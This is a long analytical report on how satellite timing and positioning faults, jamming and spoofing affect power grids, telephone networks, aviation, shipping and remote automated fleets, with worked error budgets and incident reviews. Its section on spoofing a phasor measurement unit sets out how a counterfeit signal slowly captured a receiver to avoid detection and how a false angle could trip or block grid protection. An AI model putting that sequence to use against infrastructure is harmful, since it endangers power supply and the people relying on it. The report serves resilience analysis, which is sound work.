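From 2 August 2028, the same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados advises providers to check whether their systems still count as safety components.

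### What binds operators today

As of early October 2026, operators have much more advice than law on machine learning. The December 2025 guidance and NIST's framework are both voluntary. ExecutiveGov reported this month that the US National Security Agency has since urged owners of operational technology in defence and national security to verify every user, device and connection continuously. That advice is mainly about keeping intruders out rather than how much control to give AI.

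The parts of the EU's AI Act already in force ban certain uses of AI and require some systems to be transparent, but these rules have little to do with controlling equipment such as pumps. Companies must also promote knowledge of AI among their staff, though Abreu Advogados notes that they no longer have to ensure a specific level.

Older laws apply whether or not a system uses machine learning. National laws under the EU's NIS2 Directive require operators in essential sectors to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. In North America, companies that run the main power grid must follow mandatory reliability and cybersecurity standards. Nuclear operators must satisfy their regulator that safety systems are adequate. An operator who let a learned component control a valve would still have to follow whichever rules applied, but none of these rules generally limits machine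 learning to giving advice.

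## What lost or false satellite time does to power grids and telephone networks

A fault in satellite time can reach thousands of receivers at once. Some expect the resulting failures to spread to other systems, while others expect local clocks and backup feeds to absorb the fault. The outcome depends largely on how large a time error each piece of equipment can tolerate and how long its own clock can stay within that limit.

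### Timing in a power grid

Most of a power grid works without exact time, including generators' response to changes in frequency and the ordinary relays that trip a line when its current is too high. Control centres have long calculated the condition of the whole grid from many imperfect measurements, including those of power flow, a process called state estimation.

A phasor measurement unit does need exact time. It records the voltage angle at one point on the grid, so that engineers can compare it with the angle elsewhere. A clock error produces a false angle:

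phase error in degrees = 360 × frequency × time error

On a 60 Hz grid, an error of one microsecond shifts the angle by 0.0216°. The technical standard for these units allows a total error of 1%. If the whole error is in the angle, 1% corresponds to 0.01 radians, or 0.573°, so the largest acceptable time error is

0.573 / (360 × 60) = 0.0000265 seconds

or 26.5 microseconds. On a 50 Hz grid, the limit is 31.8 microseconds.

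Locating a fault on a power line requires more accurate time. A fault sends a pulse towards each end of the line at nearly the speed of light, and the difference between the two arrival times gives its position. If the clock at one end is wrong by a microsecond, the calculated position moves by 150 metres. *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems* (Lombardi, 2021), a report for NIST, gives a requirement of one microsecond for a line with towers 300 metres apart. If both clocks were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the repair crew would be sent to the next tower. This would delay the repair but would not cut off anyone's power.

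Some protective relays also compare the current entering a line with the current leaving it. Many line up the two readings by measuring the delay on their communications link, but others use satellite time. An error of 13.7 microseconds at one end of a 60 Hz line creates a false difference of about 0.5% of the current, which is too small to matter. An error of one millisecond creates a difference of about 37%, which could make a relay falsely detect a fault.

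### Timing in a telephone network

Many mobile base stations transmit on one frequency and receive on another. They need an accurate frequency, typically to within 50 parts per billion, but don't need the exact time.

Other base stations transmit and listen on a single frequency, so all the stations in an area transmit at the same time and then listen for phones at the same time. Newer 4G and 5G networks use this method more than older networks did. If one station's clock is late, it is still transmitting when its neighbours start to listen, and its signal can drown out the much weaker signals from phones. Industry specifications therefore require each station to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference.

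Fixed telephone networks are more tolerant of timing errors. When two digital networks exchange calls, they lose or repeat a short block of data each time their clocks drift another 125 microseconds apart. The international limit on the frequency error of a network's main clock is one part in 100 billion. Two clocks at that limit, one fast and one slow, would take 72 days to drift that far apart.

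| Use of time | Largest acceptable error | Effect of a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a fault to the nearest tower | 1 microsecond | Repair crew goes to the wrong tower |
| Base stations sharing a frequency | About 1.5 microseconds | Stations interfere with one another |
| Phasor measurement at 60 Hz | 26.5 microseconds | Angle is outside the 1% standard |
| Digital links between telephone networks | 125 microseconds | A short block of data is lost or repeated |

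According to Lombardi, engineers wrote many industrial timing specifications around the accuracy GPS could readily provide. The equipment therefore depended on GPS from the start.

### How long a clock lasts without satellites

A satellite-controlled clock contains an oscillator, usually made of quartz, and a receiver that keeps correcting the oscillator's frequency. When the signal disappears, the clock goes into holdover and relies on the oscillator alone. If the frequency is wrong by a constant fraction, the time error grows steadily:

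time error = fractional frequency error × time since the signal was lost

A day has 86,400 seconds. To drift by less than 1.5 microseconds in a day, a clock therefore needs a frequency error below

0.0000015 / 86,400 = 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

or 1.7 parts in 100 billion. The table applies the same calculation to several clocks. The figures for the wristwatch, rubidium and caesium clocks follow Lombardi's estimates of their accuracy, and the figure for oven-controlled quartz, which a heater keeps at a constant temperature, is an illustration.

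| Clock running alone | Frequency error | Time to drift 1.5 microseconds | Time to drift 26.5 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz wristwatch | 6 parts in a million | A quarter of a second | 4 seconds |
| Oven-controlled quartz | 1 part in a billion | 25 minutes | 7 hours |
| Rubidium | 3 parts in 10 billion | 83 minutes | 1 day |
| Caesium, worst case | 1 part in a trillion | 17 days | 10 months |
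| Caesium, best case | 1 part in 100 trillion | Nearly 5 years | 84 years |

Real clocks can do better at first because the satellites have only just corrected their frequency. The frequency then drifts, and the time error grows with the square of the time since the signal was lost. A clock that starts out perfect and whose frequency changes by one part in 100 billion each day will be wrong by 0.4 microseconds after one day, 1.7 after two and 21 after seven. The clock would be accurate enough for phasor measurement for a week, but a base station that shares a frequency could rely on it for less than two days.

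Caesium clocks would solve the problem, but Lombardi considers them too expensive, too large and too hard to maintain for widespread use. Telephone companies instead install a few at central sites and send their time or frequency to other sites over the network.

These differences affect how far to trust the cost estimates from Flytkjær and Sabri, who assumed that British phone networks could manage for seven days without satellite time. That is plausible for stations that need only an accurate frequency or are fed by a caesium clock, but a station that shares a frequency and has only a quartz clock would probably fail on the first day.

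### What failed and what held in January 2016

The GPS error of 26 January 2016 shows how real networks coped with false time. It began when the US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite. *SVN 23* (Curry, 2016), a presentation by the founder of the British timing company Chronos, suggests that someone triggered a software bug by clearing the satellite's values in a database before removing it rather than after.

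The fault was in a correction that the satellites broadcast. GPS keeps its own time, and receivers apply the correction to convert it to UTC, the world's official time. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues found in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that 15 satellites, half of those in service, broadcast a false correction at some point over nearly 14 hours.

The correction included a fixed error of 13.7 microseconds and a small rate of change. Receivers that applied the rate extended it over the 625 days since the correction's reference date in May 2014, which reduced their error to 13.0 microseconds. Receivers that ignored the rate were wrong by the full 13.7 microseconds.

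Positions remained accurate because receivers calculate them from GPS time, which was still right. The BBC's *UK radio disturbance caused by satellite network bug* claimed that some positions would have been wrong by nearly 4 km. Light travels that far in 13 microseconds, but positions would have been off by that distance only if the error had been in the signals' travel times.

Receivers could have detected the false correction by its date, since each correction is normally valid for six days and this one was nearly two years old. Kovach and colleagues found that receivers that checked the date ignored the false correction, and that every place on Earth could always receive at least one correct version. But few timing receivers seem to have checked the date. Lombardi (2016), in *2016 Report on GPS Time Transfer Activities at NIST*, looked at data from about 80 timing receivers and found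 that only about ten were unaffected. Yao, Lombardi and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks*, estimated that many thousands of clocks had the wrong time.

On a 60 Hz grid, a timing error of 13.7 microseconds produces a phase error of about 0.3°, roughly half the limit for phasor measurements, so only a minor effect on electricity was expected. Dagle (2016), in *An update on recent GPS timing issues*, collected reports from North American users of phasor measurements and found alarms about lost synchronisation but no significant effect on measurements or operations.

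The same error was nine times the limit for base stations that share a frequency, large enough that mobile networks could have failed. Chronos Technology's *GPS Anomaly Event* describes 11 networks that the company supported. Many of their timing units compared GPS with their own oscillators, detected a sudden jump and stopped using the satellite signal. The units then switched to a backup feed or went into holdover.

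The results depended mainly on what backup each network had:

- **Mobile operator with rubidium clocks and network feeds:** no adverse effect.
- **Another mobile operator:** every timing unit of one type rejected GPS and switched to a feed from a different telephone company.
- **Global fixed-line network:** about 40 units went into holdover because they had no backup feed. Rubidium clocks kept the risk to calls low.
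- **British transport network:** about 30% of the timing units caused telephone switches to reject their signal and run on their own clocks. The units showed no visible alarm.

Chronos reports that none of its customers' problems led to a loss of traffic. Its staff did much to prevent this by handling more than 2,000 alarms and messages from one customer and nearly 2,500 from another. The last faults appeared about 37 hours after the US Air Force said it had fixed the problem. Chronos sells timing equipment and support, so it has an interest in presenting both as valuable. It mentions "more catastrophic impacts" on networks it did not support, but gives no details.

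Digital radio fared worse. Neighbouring transmitters broadcast the same programmes on the same frequency, so they can interfere with each other if their timing differs. The BBC blamed the GPS error for its reception problems, and one listener near Sheffield reported almost no indoor reception of its national stations for two days. Curry points out that some transmitters had a second GPS receiver, but this did not protect them from the fault.

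Mobile phones were only mildly affected in 2016, but this is weak evidence about today's networks. British operators then relied mainly on base stations that send and receive on separate frequencies and so do not need exact time. Chronos warned that later 4G services would be much more sensitive. Alves and colleagues noted in 2025 that the main standards process for mobile networks had still not made resilience a core requirement.

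### When a whole constellation fails

The week-long Galileo outage of July 2019 began with a malfunction in the ground centres that calculate the satellites' orbits and clock corrections. The satellites kept transmitting, but their data became too old to use, and Galileo's operators warned users not to rely on it. Receivers could therefore treat the constellation as lost. There seem to be no reports that the outage caused trouble in power grids or telephone networks.

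The Russian constellation, GLONASS, failed in a more dangerous way on 1 April 2014. According to Curry, all its satellites broadcast corrupt data for 11 hours, causing very large position errors. A receiver that used only GLONASS had nothing to compare the data with. One that also used GPS could detect the disagreement, but would need a third source or a good local clock to tell which constellation was wrong.

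### Spoofing a phasor measurement unit

An attacker can create a much larger time error than the one in 2016. *Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks* (Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler, 2012) describes a test of this at the University of Texas with the defence company Northrop Grumman. The researchers put two phasor measurement units in the same room, where both should have recorded almost the same angle. One unit took its time from a receiver with genuine GPS signals, and the other from a receiver in a shielded tent, where both genuine and counterfeit signals reached it by radio.

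A second account by the same team, *Going Up Against Time*, gives the sequence:

1. For about ten minutes, the counterfeit signal slowly took control of the receiver and moved its time by 2 microseconds.
2. The team then made the false time change faster. After about 680 seconds, a little over 11 minutes from the start, the error passed 26.5 microseconds and the unit broke the 1% standard.
3. After about 870 seconds, the error was around 400 microseconds and the angle was wrong by close to 10°.
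4. After about 1,370 seconds, the team stopped the attack. The receiver lost the satellite signal and showed an alarm on its front panel, but it kept sending time from its internal clock. The phasor unit accepted this for about half an hour, and the error grew to at least 70°.

The last step shows that an alarm is of little use if it doesn't reach the equipment that depends on the clock.

The test did not involve a working power grid. To show what a false angle could do, Shepard and colleagues describe a transmission link in Mexico where automatic equipment compares the angle at the two ends. The difference is normally below 7° and rises to 14° if both main lines fail. Above 10°, the equipment disconnects hydroelectric generators to protect them. This is conventional automation with a fixed threshold and no machine learning.

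An attacker who added 10° at one end could disconnect the generators needlessly. An attacker could also subtract 7° before cutting both main lines, so the equipment would measure a difference of only 7° and leave the generators connected when they should be shut down. In either case, only one clock has to be wrong. If both clocks had the same error, the difference between the angles would stay correct, so a local attack could do more harm to this equipment than a false time that reached the whole country.

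### Why false time can be worse than lost time

When the satellite signal is lost, the local clock starts out accurate and drifts slowly. In the table above, a rubidium clock takes about a day to reach the phasor limit. The attackers in Texas used a false signal to reach that limit in 11 minutes, and spent most of that time on the first 2 microseconds of error to avoid detection.

A false signal also undermines the backup. The receiver corrects its oscillator to match the satellites, so counterfeit signals make the oscillator run at the wrong rate. If the receiver later goes into holdover, it starts with the wrong time and may keep drifting further from the correct one.

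A good local clock can still help if the equipment compares it with the satellites before accepting a correction, as many telephone timing units did in 2016. During the slow first stage of the Texas attack, the false time moved about ten times as fast as the rubidium clock in the table would drift, and in the later stages up to 11,000 times as fast. To stay within that clock's normal drift, the attackers would have needed a full day to break the phasor standard, or ten months against even the worst caesium clock in the table.

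Losing satellite time is more dangerous the longer it lasts, because a timing unit that rejects a false signal is safe only while its backup feed or holdover clock stays accurate. Lombardi wrote that the effect of a long, widespread GPS outage on mobile phone networks would "likely be staggering". The RNT Foundation republished that passage in *The impact of a long lasting, widespread GPS outage* (2021) as part of its campaign for backups.

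### A timing failure in Greek air traffic control

Timing trouble can also start inside a telephone network. *FIR Αθηνών* (2026), an account of the official inquiry by the Cypriot newspaper Philenews, reports that on the morning of 4 January 2026 loud continuous noise blocked the main, backup and emergency radio frequencies that Greek air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots. The noise spread across the country within minutes, with about 80 aircraft in Greek airspace. Telephone and data links to neighbouring countries also failed.

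The inquiry into the Athens airspace blackout blamed a loss of synchronisation between several kinds of telecommunications equipment, according to Dnews' *Report Blames Outdated Systems for Athens Airspace Blackout That Disrupted European Flights* (2026). This switched on many radio transmitters and kept them transmitting. Controllers stopped accepting air traffic, and delays spread to other parts of Europe. Full service returned at 16:53, after engineers resynchronised the equipment and rerouted the network's data.

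Neither account mentions satellite time or machine learning. The equipment used an old transmission technology that depends on synchronised clocks and that its manufacturer no longer supported. The telephone company had warned the aviation authority about this in 2019. During the failure, the telephone company's control centre showed the circuits as working, and the lack of fault logs made the cause hard to find.

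The Greek failure clearly shows how a timing fault can spread. Equipment that fell out of sync activated transmitters, which blocked the radio channels, and the loss of radio closed the airspace. Spare transmitters could not help because the frequencies were unusable. But the disruption stayed within aviation and its communications, the inquiry found no danger to aircraft, and the system recovered the same day.

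### How far a timing fault could spread

No well-documented timing fault has yet caused a cascade between a power grid and a telephone network. In 2016, thousands of clocks failed from a shared cause, as those who expect wide failures predict, but most of the reported harm was limited to the equipment that used the clocks. The error was brief, and for the grid it was small. A fault lasting weeks would exhaust many of the backups that worked in 2016, and telephone networks would probably suffer before power grids because they tolerate less timing error. In the American cost study by O'Connor and colleagues, a 30-day outage likewise costs telecommunications far more than it costs the electricity sector.

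To cause a large blackout, a spoofed signal would have to reach the right receivers and pass any check against local clocks. The false angles would have to control equipment directly instead of appearing on an operator's screen. The grid would also have to be so heavily loaded that losing the affected generators or lines would overload others. The Texas tests demonstrated the first step on one receiver. Shepard and colleagues argue that a cascade could follow "in the presence of other exacerbating factors". They cite the North American blackout of 2003 as an example of how one could develop, although that blackout involved neither spoofing nor phasor measurements.

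The US Department of Homeland Security reached a similar judgement in an assessment quoted in E&E News' *GPS vulnerabilities could open grid to hacks*. The department found that the electricity sector had enough backup to withstand most GPS disruptions, but that spoofing several targets could cause significant outages. It expected the risk to rise as grids relied more on phasor measurements. The assessment is several years old, so its finding about backup holds only where operators still use phasor measurements mainly for monitoring.

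Humphreys, who helped run the Texas tests, says he is now "most concerned about aviation", according to *GNSS* (2025), a news item from his research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory.

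## How far false positions spread in aviation and shipping

An aircraft shares its satellite-derived position among its onboard systems and broadcasts it to everyone nearby. Ships do much the same, so a false position rarely stays in one receiver. Opinions differ on how much harm it does before a crew, a controller or an independent instrument detects it.

### From the receiver to the controller's screen

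In an airliner, the satellite receiver feeds the flight management system, which calculates the aircraft's position and guides the autopilot along the route. The flight management system can also use radio beacons on the ground and an inertial system, which tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation. A typical airline inertial system drifts by up to about two nautical miles an hour, so a counterfeit signal that shifts the satellite position by one mile an hour looks like ordinary inertial drift, while a shift of 50 miles in a minute obviously conflicts with the inertial position.

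A false signal can also corrupt the backup, the inertial system, because some aircraft use satellite positions to correct it. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) warned crews of this risk and recommended fully realigning the inertial system before each flight into an area with known spoofing. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who run international flights, led the work, which involved 950 participants from across the industry (OPSGROUP, *GPS Spoofing*, 2024).

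The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a map of the ground. If a false signal places a cruising aircraft inside a mountain, the crew hears an urgent order to pull up. A false position over the sea could keep the system silent as the aircraft approached high ground. A simpler set of warnings works without satellites, using a radio altimeter that measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. These warnings can't detect high ground ahead of the aircraft.

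AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) quotes the group's finding that the terrain warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once genuine GPS returns. The group also called the number of false alerts "astounding" and feared that crews were getting used to them.

The receiver supplies time as well as position. Controllers and crews exchange some instructions as timestamped text messages, and a ground system may reject a message if the aircraft's clock is several minutes wrong. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025), a presentation for the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), lists failures of air traffic systems that use satellite time among the possible effects of interference.

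If an aircraft's position data is false, ADS-B automatically broadcasts the false position to controllers and other aircraft. A controller whose own equipment is working properly can then see the aircraft in the wrong place.

Radar can expose the mistake because it measures distance by timing a radio signal's round trip. For an aircraft 150 km away, the round trip takes one millisecond. If ADS-B puts the same aircraft at 120 km, the trip should take 0.8 milliseconds, so the two sources disagree. The collision-avoidance systems on airliners also measure distance by timing radio replies. Over oceans and remote areas, where there is no radar, controllers have less to check ADS-B positions against.

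### From the receiver to ports and insurers

A ship's receiver sends the ship's position to its electronic chart and, on many ships, to an autopilot that follows a planned track. If the false position shifts half a mile east, the autopilot steers half a mile west, and the chart shows the ship on course. The jammer in the 2009 *Galatea* trial turned a ship this way without any fault in its steering.

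The receiver also feeds the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's name, position, course and speed. Zak Kassas, an electrical engineer at Ohio State University, says spoofing sends false AIS positions to nearby vessels, shore authorities, insurers and tracking companies, and can fill the map with "ghost ships". Smugglers and illegal fishing fleets also falsify AIS data, so an insurer who sees a tanker's AIS position in a forbidden port may not know whether the owner or a distant spoofer is responsible for the reported position.

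One transmitter misleading 50 ships at once is a common-mode failure. The error spreads further when someone with a working receiver acts on a false broadcast. A port might hold a berth for a ship that is still six hours away and keep another waiting outside.

Ships have independent checks too. Radar shows other vessels and the coastline by their echoes, and in clear weather the crew can look out of the window. But the crew may have little time to use these checks. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close one nautical mile in two and a half minutes. In the Strait of Hormuz, where the shipping lanes are about two miles wide, a position error of only one mile can take a ship from the middle of its lane past the edge.

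The war between the United States and Iran brought spoofing to the Persian Gulf in 2026. According to Kassas, ships there broadcast positions on land, or miles from where they were, without setting off any alarm. He stresses that the interference was persistent, so crews could not wait for it to end. A person can easily spot the error when a ship appears on land, but a crew that knows AIS is wrong still lacks the correct position of a ship hidden by fog or beyond radar range.

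### What the figures count

The best-known figure for aviation is 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) attributes it to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation body. The figure appears in ICAO's *RASG-MID Annual Safety Report 2020-2024*, which covers the Middle East, but ICAO credits it to the International Air Transport Association (IATA). It counts reports that airlines submitted to an IATA database, 25,756 of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing.

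Faqir also gives results from a second IATA database, which holds data recorded by the aircraft. It contained 998,073 losses of GPS signal over the same period. Because it covers fewer flights, rates are a better comparison than totals. There were about 80 recorded losses per 1,000 flights, compared with 0.77 reports per 1,000. Crews evidently report only a small share of the losses, although some recorded losses will have had causes other than interference, and one flight can lose the signal several times.

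The two databases also show different trends. Reported events rose by 107%, but recorded losses rose by only 21%. Better reporting could explain part of the gap, and so could a shift from jamming to spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may never record a loss.

The recordings provide the best evidence that false positions reach other equipment. They contain 15,023 terrain warnings during cruise, when an airliner is normally far above any mountain, and the number rose by 231%. Most came from around Cairo, which also had the most reports of spoofing. Recorded signal losses were most common around Ankara, Nicosia and Sofia. This pattern, which does not depend on what pilots choose to report, suggests that false signals cause many of the warnings.

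| Figure | What it counts | Origin | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,253 | Airline reports of jamming or spoofing | IATA | January 2023 to September 2024 |
| 998,073 | GPS losses in flight recordings | IATA | January 2023 to September 2024 |
| 15,023 | Terrain warnings in cruise in flight recordings | IATA | January 2023 to September 2024 |
| 41,000 | Flights that met spoofing (estimate) | GPS Spoofing Workgroup | 15 July to 15 August 2024 |

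EconoTimes wrongly describes the GPS Spoofing Workgroup as ICAO's. The group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights works out at about 1,280 a day, roughly consistent with its statement that an average of 1,500 flights a day encountered spoofing by August 2024. OPSGROUP credits its earlier daily counts to Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services in *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (2024).

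Some comparisons based on these figures are unreliable. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup describes the rise from 300 flights a day to 1,500 as a 500% increase, but it is 400%. OPSGROUP had earlier published averages of 200 a day for the first quarter of 2024 and 900 for the second, which are inconsistent with an average of 300 over the half-year. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control industry, cites the group's report for a rise from 300 to more than 3,000 incidents a day, counting jamming and spoofing together.

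IATA's own increase of 500% is for reported spoofing per 1,000 flights, so it measures something different from the other figures. More recently, Avi-Go's *GPS Spoofing in Aviation Surged 193% Between 2023 and 2025* attributes the 193% figure and a 67% rise in jamming to IATA. The smaller increase in spoofing over a longer period may mean that it became less common after 2024, but IATA could also have changed its baseline. All the counts show that interference grew a great deal from 2023.

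The evidence for shipping is thinner. Gaur (2026), in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, reports that early 2026 brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record. Gaur draws on the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), but does not give a number, explain how the jamming was counted or identify who kept the record. Kassas writes that maritime authorities reported hundreds of affected ships a day. A record is plausible given the war, but the claim can't be compared with the aviation figures.

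### Bursts from Russian satellites

Ground transmitters cause most interference, and the curvature of the Earth limits their reach. A jammer in space could cover a continent. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys found in *Chasing Lightning* (2026) that brief bursts from space had been disturbing satellite navigation in Europe, Greenland and Canada since 2019.

The researchers, from the University of Texas and Stanford, used public data from 165 reference stations that record the strength of navigation signals every second. Strength here means the ratio of signal to noise, in decibels. They looked for short dips with a simple calculation:

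drop = average of the readings 3 seconds before and 3 seconds after − reading now

If the readings were 45, 39 and 45 decibels, the drop would be 6 decibels. The method averages the drop over all the satellites a station is tracking, and its alarm is set so that random noise triggers it once in 10,000 readings. A station therefore gives about nine false alarms a day, but three independent stations would all give a false alarm in the same second only once in a trillion seconds. On 9 June 2021, 58 stations from Finland to Italy and Greenland detected a dip at the same moment.

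Clements and colleagues found 75 days on which at least one station's reading fell by 5 decibels or more. The largest fall was 10 decibels, which cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to a tenth. The bursts lasted less than ten seconds and mostly came during working hours on weekdays. A solar storm also disturbed the stations in November 2025, but it affected several frequencies for minutes at a time across the sunlit side of the Earth.

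The source had to be at least 1,200 km high to be above the horizon at every station that detected the 2021 burst. That still left 201 satellites, excluding known debris and rocket bodies. The researchers needed a recording of the interference itself, and on 11 February 2026 receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim both captured a single burst. The difference in its arrival time shows how much nearer the source was to one receiver than to the other.

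Each measurement limits the source to a curved surface in space. The team made 40 measurements over two seconds and compared them with the public catalogue of orbits. Two satellites fitted the timing. One belonged to SpaceX's Starlink network and was over the Pacific, below the horizon for every affected station. The other was Cosmos 2546, a Russian satellite that watches for missile launches. No other satellite fitted until the researchers allowed for catalogue errors of 500 km, and these errors are normally a few kilometres.

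The evidence is very strong for that burst and weaker for the rest. Cosmos 2546 was launched in May 2020, so it cannot have caused the 2019 events. But on all 75 days, at least one satellite from the same early-warning constellation, EKS, was high in the sky over every affected station. Clements and colleagues call it "highly probable" that the constellation is responsible. GPS World's *Todd Humphreys* reports that at least three of the 75 cases are tied to particular satellites. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026) says that the Spanish company GMV reached the same conclusion independently and that US Air Force officials confirmed it.

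Both sides accept that Russia transmitted the signals deliberately, but they disagree about whether it meant to interfere. SoylentNews' *Mystery of GPS interference across Europe raises questions about Russian motives*, which reproduces much of an Ars Technica report, quotes Humphreys as saying he can no longer call the interference accidental "with confidence". The interference peaks about 2 megahertz above the centre of the main GPS frequency. He suspects that Russia has been testing a jammer slightly off that frequency and could retune it in a war.

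Richard Bowden of GMV suggests that the bursts may be short messages to the ground, and says his team cannot be sure that they are malicious. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that anyone would give such important satellites a second function, according to Jalopnik's *Russia Might Have Space-Based GPS Jamming Capabilities*. The working hours fit either a test programme or routine communications. The bursts also appear in a second band, near a frequency used by China's BeiDou navigation satellites. That is an odd choice for a weapon aimed only at the West, but it does not rule out a general jamming capability. An EU investigation might settle the matter, but SoylentNews reports that its results are classified.

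The Radionavigation Laboratory acknowledges that the bursts have so far caused no major disruption. An inertial system with a typical speed error drifts only a few metres in ten seconds. A longer or stronger transmission would seriously threaten several satellite navigation systems at once, because Galileo and BeiDou signals on the same centre frequency weakened along with GPS. A receiver that could also use other bands would be better protected, since Clements and colleagues saw no such interference near two lower GPS frequencies.

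### Accidents blamed on interference

Kassas states as fact that GPS interference ran the container ship *MSC Antonia* aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 and caused tanker collisions in the Strait of Hormuz. He cites no official finding for either claim, and his laboratory develops alternatives to GPS. Erratic AIS tracks can show that a ship's receiver was disturbed, but not whether the crew was relying on it or what they could see on radar.

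In the best-known of the Hormuz collisions, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* hit each other near the strait in June 2025. Interference was widespread at the time, and many press reports mentioned it. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said its preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. A false position can lead to a misjudgement, so both explanations could be true, but the ministry did not make that connection. Gaur reports an increased risk of collision in the Gulf in 2026 but names no particular accident.

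The fatal accident most often linked to interference is the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 in December 2024, which killed 38 people. Kassas writes that a Russian air-defence system hit the aircraft after GPS interference had caused it to divert. Even on this account, interference only helped put the aircraft in danger, and the weapon brought it down. Kazakhstan's preliminary report of February 2025 described a loss of GPS and holes made by metal objects from outside the aircraft. In October 2025, President Putin said that Russian missiles had exploded close to the aircraft. This evidence falls well short of showing that interference was a primary cause.

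Kassas also says that jamming forced an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, into an emergency landing in 2025, but the aircraft landed normally in Bulgaria. The tracking company Flightradar24 found that the plane had broadcast good GPS signal quality throughout the flight, and the Bulgarian prime minister later told parliament that there was no evidence of jamming.

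### Flights that carried on

Apart from these disputed cases, tens of thousands of flights have met interference and landed safely. Crews can continue on inertial navigation and ground beacons, and controllers can direct them by radar. TTN Worldwide's *Air transport safety performance stays strong* reports IATA's view that several backup systems support safety when satellite navigation fails, although IATA still calls the risk unacceptable. A few weeks before the Azerbaijan Airlines crash, even the RNT Foundation conceded in *65% Increase in GPS loss rate in 2024* (2024) that "nothing really bad has happened yet", apart from wasted fuel, money and time.

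IATA found no accident related to satellite interference in the Middle East and North Africa in 2024, according to the Oman Observer's *Jump in fatal aviation accidents in 2024* (2025). This is useful evidence because spoofing is so common there. However, OER Live's *Air travel remains safest in the GCC, MENA region* explains that IATA's safety report leaves out accidents connected with conflict zones, where interference is most common.

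A month of safe flights also cannot establish that the risk is small. If none of the 41,000 flights spoofed in one month of summer 2024 ended in an accident, the calculation engineers use for failure-free testing shows with 95% confidence only that spoofing causes an accident in fewer than about one in 13,700 spoofed flights. The worldwide rate of fatal accidents that year was about one in 5.8 million flights. Spoofing could therefore make a flight hundreds of times more dangerous, and the month could still pass without an accident.

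The safe flights show that a false position seldom gets past every independent check, but they also had crews who could compare instruments and disregard the wrong one. In *GPS spoofing*, an article from Norway's civil aviation authority, Hytten relays the workgroup's advice to keep inertial navigation as a backup. That backup is weaker in aircraft whose inertial systems accept corrections from GPS.

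### If learned systems read the broadcasts

Nearly all the equipment described here is ordinary automation. Flight management systems, terrain warning systems, ship autopilots, ADS-B and AIS follow programmed rules, and machine learning is not given as a cause in any account of these incidents.

Replacing those rules with a learned component would not by itself make a false position more harmful. A tanker 20 nautical miles from port and travelling at 12 knots will arrive in an hour and 40 minutes. If AIS shows it 80 nautical miles from port, dividing distance by speed gives six hours and 40 minutes, and a learned model would probably make much the same mistake.

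The error could spread further if the model also used other ships' positions to estimate congestion. Fifty ghost ships outside the port would then change the predicted arrival times of vessels whose own broadcasts were correct. Several ports that bought the same model might reroute ships because of the same error. A developer who trained a new version on AIS records from the Gulf in 2026 would need to remove the false tracks, or the model could treat impossible routes as normal.

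Range checks like those for the water tank would catch the most obvious errors before they reached the model, since a ship that appears to move 60 nautical miles in a minute would have to be travelling at 3,600 knots. A false position that drifts from the true one at two knots would go undetected unless the port compared it with coastal radar.

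## What automated fleets and remote equipment do when their link fails

A ship's crew can look out of the window when the chart seems wrong, but equipment with nobody on board may need a working connection to remote staff, and enough of them to respond. If either is missing, the equipment enters its fallback state, in which it may keep working, stop somewhere safe or stop where it blocks others.

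In February 2022, about 5,800 wind turbines lost their satellite link and kept generating. In August 2025, about two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifted for almost an hour. Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. At least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026.

### Turbines that kept generating

The American company Viasat sells broadband through KA-SAT, a satellite that serves Europe. On 24 February 2022, around the time Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers cut off tens of thousands of its customers. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they got in through a badly configured device that gave staff remote access to the network. They then reached the system that manages customers' modems and sent genuine commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote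 data that the modems needed to connect.

Most of the modems outside Ukraine went offline over about 45 minutes. The attack did not damage the satellite, and Viasat's government customers on the same satellite kept their service because they used a separate part of the network. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists one press report in which American officials blamed the Russian military and another in which a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications".

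Some of the modems connected wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts, to their manufacturer, Enercon. In a statement republished by Evwind, Enercon said that the turbines were still producing electricity in automatic mode and that only its own service link had failed. According to a later statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output when necessary.

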